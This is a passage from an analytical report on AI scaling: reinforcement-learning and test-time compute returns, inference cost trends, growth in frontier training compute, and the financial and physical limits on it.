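The curves are more useful for choosing between methods. Some recipes that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones, so a researcher who runs a short trial can choose the wrong recipe unless they also estimate the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, calculating the final layer with greater numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but also raised the ceiling. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the small model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Each ceiling therefore applies only to a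 particular model, recipe and set of problems. Developers can raise it, but using a larger model or allowing longer answers makes each answer more expensive.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a different curve. They ran reinforcement learning on the Qwen2.5 family of models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the failure rate L fell as a power law of compute:

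log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

The slope k rises with the number of parameters N, so larger models improve more when compute is multiplied by the same factor, but k approaches a limit, K_max. The gain from size was already shrinking beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because it could take more training steps. Curves fitted to the smaller models predicted the largest model's slope well, and the same functional form fitted the Llama 3 family.

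The two studies' results conflict when extrapolated far enough. Tan and colleagues' power law has no floor, so the failure rate approaches zero, while an S-curve with a ceiling of 0.61 means that 39% of attempts fail however long training lasts. Both can fit the measured range because the middle of an S-curve looks much like a power law. The S-curve is the safer guide for long runs, for the same reason that a loss curve needs a floor. *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also describes the pattern across recent work as saturating.

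Tan and colleagues also found that gains from training on mathematics transferred poorly to other subjects. Their models improved on unseen mathematics tests of every difficulty but barely improved at writing code or answering science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and code together and got predictable curves for both. Broad ability probably requires checkable problems in many fields, which someone has to build. Existing problems can be reused to some extent, since repeating a smaller set up to 25 times did no significant harm in Tan and colleagues' runs, though 100 repetitions did.

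### Spending more on each answer

A trained model can use extra computation in several ways. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, in which it tries an approach, checks it and starts again if it fails. It can also produce many separate answers. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being right, ten attempts have a 40% chance of including at least one correct answer, and a hundred have a 99% chance. This helps only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer. A program can often do this for code. Elsewhere, the usual substitute is the most common answer, which fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. A third method is search, in which the model proposes several possible next steps, a scoring method ranks them, and the model continues from the best.

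When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. One showed the score rising with reinforcement-learning compute and the other with test-time compute. Both charts had logarithmic horizontal axes, and the points lay on fairly straight lines. Ord reads the second chart as showing the score rise from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times more test-time compute.

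A straight line on such a chart means

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

so each tenfold increase adds the same b points, here about 30. Suppose an answer costs one cent when the model scores 20%. It would cost ten cents at 50% and a dollar at 80%. The two gains look identical on the chart, but the first adds nine cents to the price and the second adds ninety. The line also has to bend eventually, because no score can pass 100%.

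Ord finds nearly the same slope for later models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME and several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. For other combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80% or climb more slowly. Test-time compute can be expensive even where it improves scores. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3, the successor to o1, at a high setting on ARC-AGI.

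### Why the early gains were cheap

Ord's argument begins with the other o1 chart, where 100 times more reinforcement-learning compute raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. The line is half as steep as the one for test-time compute, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude. A developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute.

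He checks this against o3. Over four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning across o1 and o3, the AIME score rose from about 26% to 88%, or roughly 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase. On other tests, o3, with about ten times o1's reinforcement learning, matched o1 using about a third of the tokens, as the exchange rate implies.

Ord then extends the chain to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. By two earlier estimates, matching such a step through test-time compute alone takes about 1,000 times more. Ord doubles those three orders of magnitude to six, so a gain the size of one GPT generation would need a million times more reinforcement learning. The million-fold figure is the shakiest part of the argument because it multiplies two rough conversion rates that come from different models and tests.

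Ord argues that reinforcement learning improved o1 and o3 so much, despite these poor returns, because it started from almost no compute. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and raises reinforcement learning compute tenfold at each step.

| Reinforcement-learning compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
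| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

The first two tenfold increases multiply reinforcement learning compute by 100 but only double total training compute. The third multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Reinforcement learning compute can grow much faster than the total only while its share is small, so this period of faster growth can happen only once.

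According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Reinforcement learning compute could therefore grow 27-fold before the two were equal. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. In October 2025, Ord thought that the other leading developers were close to it, and that perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute remained.

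Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. If part of it came from quickly scaling up an input that had used only a small share of compute, that part cannot repeat unless developers find another input with a similarly small share. Forecasts that extend the recent trend need to account for this.

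Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, Ord was reading slopes from a few points, and better algorithms can shift the curves. Khatri and colleagues found that their recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI's methods improved by that much after o3, Ord's 10,000 would become 100. The comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows how sensitive the figure is to the slope but doesn't provide a better estimate.

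The small-base effect does not depend on the exact slope. A steeper curve would make each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning more valuable, but once reinforcement learning dominates the budget, each such increase still requires the total budget to grow nearly tenfold. Epoch AI's objection therefore changes how much capability a given budget yields, but not the arithmetic in the table.

### Whether the running costs persist

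Ord also argues that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, but that most of their improvement came from using chains of reasoning about 30 times longer. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over many users, whereas longer reasoning adds to the cost of answering every question. Leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them.

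Epoch AI accepts much of this. Reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that no amount of test-time compute could solve before, largely by enabling the model to make good use of longer outputs. But Epoch AI objects that the cost of any given level of performance then falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, a pace of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at five- to tenfold a year. At the fast end, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

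Epoch AI also gives reasons why the trend might slow. Much of the saving comes from distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Heavily distilled models tend to be brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured saving may overstate the real one. Models below a certain size also probably cannot do demanding work, however they are trained.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* offers a different reply, separating spending more on the same task from spending more because the task is larger. A model uses more tokens for a week's work than for an hour's, just as a person would be paid more. According to Redwood Research, at the task length where leading models succeed half the time, they cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer.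 On that measure, the share could rise about 33-fold before a model cost as much as the person.

Gundlach and colleagues held the tasks fixed, so their results bear more directly on Ord's claim. They combined the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks with the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

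| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result establishes very little because its interval extends below 1, which means costs could have been rising. The pace also depended on the score. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

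Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but beating the record takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from paying more. On GPQA-Diamond, the models in the main analysis improved at a rate that would raise a score of 50% to about 79% in a year. At constant cost, the score would rise to about 66%, which is roughly half the progress on the scale they used. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, holding the cost constant reduced the rate by less than a fifth. Ord's concern therefore fits the science questions much better than mathematics or programming, where Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved models without directly making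 them more expensive to run.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline in prices after adjusting for quality, as statistical offices do for computers. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices, estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores, and used a regression to measure how the price per token changed at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly, and the whole decline came from new models that were priced similarly to the ones they replaced but were more capable.

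A 40% fall is a factor of 1.7, far below five or ten. The difference is partly because Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the best value. But the cheapest fairly capable models in Zhu's own data also fell only about 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, so averaging cannot be the main reason. A price per token also doesn't reflect any fall in the number of tokens a task requires. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token roughly tripled while the cost of the result fell by two thirds.

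Zhu's estimate is fragile as well. Removing six benchmarks that models may have seen in training barely changed the ranking of models but lowered the central estimate to 29% a year. Two months in 2025 account for half of the total fall, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. An earlier version of the paper also estimated the price of a completed task. Zhu withdrew that estimate because the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026 and the data were consistent with either a rise or a fall.

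In September 2026 Epoch AI put the decline at 13-fold a year. That estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so it most closely matches the question Ord raised. For a fixed task, the evidence favours Epoch AI's view that the burden is temporary, although a five- to tenfold annual decline is a safer assumption because the estimates vary so much with method. Anyone who always wants the best model faces rising bills in the meantime. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing capacity to push the price of frontier access up further, while everyday users moved to smaller models that would soon match the frontier models of that time.

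## How training compute grows

A scaling law takes the amount of compute as given, so a forecast also needs a growth rate for compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, gives a widely used estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The trend follows the five largest models at any time and has risen about 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI's 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, which compounds to between about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold over five years.

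### Which models set the trend

Growth this fast is fairly recent. Training compute doubled about every two years from 1950 to 2010 and has doubled about every six months since, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). The exact rate depends on which models an analyst counts. A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI found the following:

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
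|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest models of any kind | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The 9.5-fold rate mostly reflects language models starting from a low base and catching up with the largest systems in other fields. The second row leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which spent most of their compute simulating games. Including them lowers that row's rate to 3.3-fold.

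Epoch AI also checked whether the trend could have predicted later models. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from there gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. But the four- to fivefold rate came from data that included GPT-4. Using only models from before June 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on the group of models. Those rates give a forecast of 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, a ninefold range that includes the GPT-4 estimate.

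### Estimating a run that the developer keeps secret

Most leading developers no longer publish training compute. Analysts can count the operations if a developer reveals a model's size and data. Otherwise they multiply the number of chips by peak speed, running time and utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips achieve. Utilisation is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, applies this method to ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30% utilisation the run used about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

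The same method works for GPT-4, though the evidence is weaker. Leaked data suggests that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 95 days at full speed would give 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the total would be 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate.

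Estimates of training compute are also uncertain because developers do not always reveal which number format they used, and chips run faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Epoch AI notes that missing details of this kind could change the estimate for one medical model fourfold.

For some models, even the hardware is secret, and training compute is estimated from comments about cost. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Epoch AI used such comments to estimate the model's training compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

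Epoch AI also infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits an S-curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, reads off the compute that matches the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed, and takes the median over several benchmarks. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The method overestimates compute for efficient models, because they score well for the compute they used. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on test-time compute. Using these estimates to test whether compute raises benchmark scores would be circular, because the method is based on the assumption that it does.

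Epoch AI's database labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of 3, "likely" if within 10, and "speculative" if within 31. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error equals 17 months of growth. Independent errors partly cancel when an analyst fits a line through many models, but an error that affects all the recent models in the same direction changes the slope.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

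Epoch AI measured how each physical factor has grown since 2018 in the largest models:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 |

On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. The three medians multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because Epoch knows the chip count for some models and the running time for others. For the models where it knows all three, the product grew 4.3-fold. Utilisation may have added another factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

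These rates are lower than fivefold because they start in 2018 and cover the ten largest models of any kind. The table's growth rates for the number and speed of chips multiply to 2.4-fold a year, which a separate dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers supports. The performance of the leading machines in that dataset grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, according to a summary that Human Progress quotes.

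### Spending and price-performance

This growth can be divided into growth in spending and growth in the compute each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of a training run is rising 3.5-fold a year and the price-performance of AI chips is rising 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

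The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the periods differ. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023, while the dashboard gives no starting year for the cost trend. Using Epoch AI's earlier price-performance estimate of 1.35-fold a year, the product would be 4.7. Both products fall within the interval of four to six, so the calculation would be unlikely to reveal a modest error in either factor.

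Price-performance also rises in steps. Epoch AI measures how much computing power the average dollar spent on AI chips buys each quarter, adjusted for inflation. That amount was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The yearly growth rate therefore depends heavily on how many chip generations fall within the period measured.

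Spending and price-performance overlap with the physical factors. Spending covers the number of chips, the hours they run, and any increase in the price of a chip. Price-performance covers only the extra speed that came without a higher price.

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost around $500 million. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the equivalent run would cost about $1.75 billion a year later and $6 billion after two years. These figures cover only the final training run. Developers spend more on experiments, and final runs account for a minority of companies' spending on research computing, according to Epoch AI.

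### Why runs stop getting longer

Developers cannot keep lengthening their runs, because a run that takes too long ends with outdated chips and methods. Suppose a company has to finish a model by a fixed date. If it starts earlier, the run has more time. If it starts later, it can use better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Let these improve together at a continuous rate r, and let d be the length of the run in years. The effective compute at the deadline is then proportional to

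d × e^(−r × d)

This is largest when d = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is about 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval, 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year, the best length is under six months. Faster software progress therefore reduces the maximum worthwhile run length, which is another case in which the trends are not independent.

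Among 38 frontier language models released since 2020, the length of training runs grew about 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI calculates that this trend will reach the ceiling on run length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year (5 divided by 1.4), unless developers add chips faster. They may be able to, since the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

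The optimum is also quite flat. By the formula, a four-month run achieves 79% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run, and a fourteen-month run achieves 87%. A company under pressure to release has little reason to extend a run from four months to eight, so the trend toward longer runs could end well before the ceiling.

The formula assumes smooth progress. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* objects that hardware improves in jumps and that most runs are too short to overlap with the release of a new chip. A company gains nothing by waiting if no better chip arrives in the meantime. Epoch AI doubts that allowing for jumps would change its conclusion much. It leaves growing budgets out of the main calculation because a developer can add newly bought chips partway through a run.

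### The model that broke the pattern

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each new GPT generation. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) infers this from outside evidence because OpenAI published neither figure.

One explanation is that larger pretraining runs no longer improved models enough to be worthwhile. News reports in late 2024 claimed this, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

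Epoch AI argues instead that post-training had become the better use of money. It estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, these techniques could let a model with $20 million of pretraining match one with $200 million, with $2 million of post-training in each case. The tenfold figure is rough and depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI says OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because doing so required more experiments, more training data and more time, and competitors left OpenAI no time.

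You also points to a shortage of chips. He estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would need at least 200,000. Such a run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI also had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute, according to its chief system architect, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*.

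The chip shortage and the cheaper alternative of post-training reinforce each other, and both imply that large runs will return once chips are plentiful and the easy gains from post-training are gone. This has happened at least once, with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI described it as its largest training run so far, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI evidently thought a larger run was worth the money, but that does not show how much of Astra's ability came from the extra compute.

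The largest models in this period were not always the best ones. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a 56-fold increase over that time. The largest training runs did grow quickly, but models such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat smaller rivals. A forecaster who attributes the progress of those years to fivefold annual growth in compute therefore overestimates the compute used by most of the leading models.

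### How little is known about 2026

No closed frontier model released in 2026 appears to have a published estimate of its training compute. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries, none from 2026. Epoch rates nine of the estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight of the models. In September 2026, it still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run in its summary of key findings. The fivefold trend therefore mostly describes 2020 to mid-2025, even on a dashboard dated November 2026.

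Even the estimates for 2025 are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of its figure for Grok 4, but elsewhere expects the two models to have cost similar amounts. Record training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, near the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, but a rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are chosen.

More is public about Astra's training hardware than about that of most closed models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia's chief executive identified them as Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training took 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to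 $1 billion, but gives no source for either figure. The cost is chip-hours multiplied by a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour.

If that unsourced duration is right, 100,000 chips at 30% to 50% utilisation would perform between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit precision, or up to 2.6 × 10²⁷ at 8-bit. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would require about 3.3 × 10²⁷ by September 2026, so Astra would be somewhat below the trend. Its run would also be about as long as GPT-4's, so OpenAI's growth since GPT-4 would have come from more and faster chips.

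Company accounts provide more recent but less direct evidence of how training compute grows. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These rates fall on either side of the 3.5-fold growth in the cost of a training run, but the spending also covers experiments and serving users, so training runs could be growing faster or slower than total spending.

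## Money, chips, power and building time as limits on compute

Keeping training compute on its fivefold trend requires more money each year and on-time delivery of chips, electricity and buildings. By late 2026, spending had exceeded the cash that most of the largest buyers generate, while the physical build-out was keeping pace with the best-known forecast from 2024.

### What the largest technology companies spend

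Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is what they spend on long-lived assets, now mostly chips and data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives these totals, with analysts' average forecasts from 2027:

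| Year | Capex | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 | about $1.1 trillion | +42% |
| 2028 to 2030 | $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year | roughly flat |

The 2026 figure includes an estimate for the last months of the year. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies named above spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and that their plans imply close to $750 billion for 2026. Not all of the increase buys more computing. Meta raised its budget in April partly because component prices were rising, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

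The hyperscalers used to pay for this out of their own profits. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, Epoch AI calculated in June that their capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, so capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter. In that quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, compared with a $36.4 billion surplus a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft still had a surplus.

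The others now depend on outside investors. Five hyperscalers issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, and Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion by selling shares. After the third-quarter results, the four largest spenders lost about $900 billion in market value. Alphabet accounted for more than half of the loss, and growth in its search business had slowed, so investors were not reacting only to AI spending.

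### What the laboratories earn

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing and pay for it with revenue and money raised from investors. Anthropic's figures are the firmest because it published its accounts in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's valuation. The operating loss was $0.7 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, or 55 cents for each dollar of revenue.

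Less is public about OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that its revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year since it first reached an annualised $1 billion, compared with tenfold for Anthropic. (Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above actual revenue over the past year.) OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. That fits press reports, based on unnamed sources, of about $16 billion for 2025. Similar reports were accurate in one case that can now be checked. They put Anthropic's compute spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second, which together almost exactly match the half-year total in the filing.

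Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it does now. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report, published before the prospectus became public, that Anthropic has $518 billion of compute commitments, most of which it cannot cancel. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), written after the public filing, attaches a $441 billion "asterisk" to the business. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. At that rate, either total would take more than a decade to spend, so the contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

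Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, using Anthropic as its test case. The accounts support this for Anthropic, which held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay for over three years of compute at the third-quarter rate. The case is weaker for the companies that build the data centres, and the argument predates the October fall in share prices.

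Revenue growth of three- or fourfold a year would normally slow as a company approaches the size of the largest firms. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes the usual expectation that growth will fall to twofold, then 50%, then 20 to 30% a year. But a slowdown at Anthropic didn't last. In early 2026 Epoch AI noted that the company's growth had dropped from tenfold to sevenfold a year, but the company's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter.

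### How long the laboratories can outgrow the world

A laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's only as long as it can keep increasing its share of the total. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates how much longer that can last. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Assuming chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running. He estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million of these and Anthropic probably more than 1 million, together 15 to 20% of the compute in operation. Counting xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta as well, all five probably used less than half.

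You calls these estimates tentative. The OpenAI figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed its data-centre power: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power roughly tripled each year, and newer chips did more with each watt, so compute grew about fourfold. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the two companies start with a 20% share and these rates persist,

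share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. Once little of the world's supply is left to take, the laboratories can grow only as fast as that supply grows.

Fourfold growth would then require a fourfold increase in the supply itself. Chip price-performance improves about 1.49-fold a year, so spending would have to rise 2.7-fold (4 ÷ 1.49) every year. It would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, around 7% of the world's present output. You concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

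The date depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If this continues, growth in the installed stock will also settle near 2.5-fold a year.

| Laboratories' growth | World growth | Time for their share to double |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years |
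| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.8 years |

Growth in the laboratories' compute may slow before they have taken all the compute that others use, because long contracts tie up much of it. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another, and the price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. In You's view, the laboratories' demand could instead increase production. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to raise its capital spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

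Analysts expect far less than 2.7-fold growth. Their forecasts in the Vanguard chart are flat after 2027, which would end the fourfold trend soon after the headroom is gone. But these forecasts deserve little weight several years out. The consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). In July, the bank UBS described visibility beyond 2027 as limited, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. The forecasts may therefore be flat mainly because analysts have no spending plans to base them on.

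### A forecast of the largest possible run

Even with enough money, AI developers need suppliers who can deliver. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by 2030. For comparison, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1 to 5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
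| Power across many sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, was likely to be feasible. Fourfold annual growth would lead to a run of that size. Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips.

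Latency is the delay while signals pass through the network and between chips. A training run's many steps have to happen in order, and latency sets a minimum time for each one, however many chips the developer owns. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that moving data between chips limits runs much sooner, beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 forecast. Processing more text in each step could overcome this, but nobody knows how much text a step can include before the model learns less from each token.

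### Electricity and the grid

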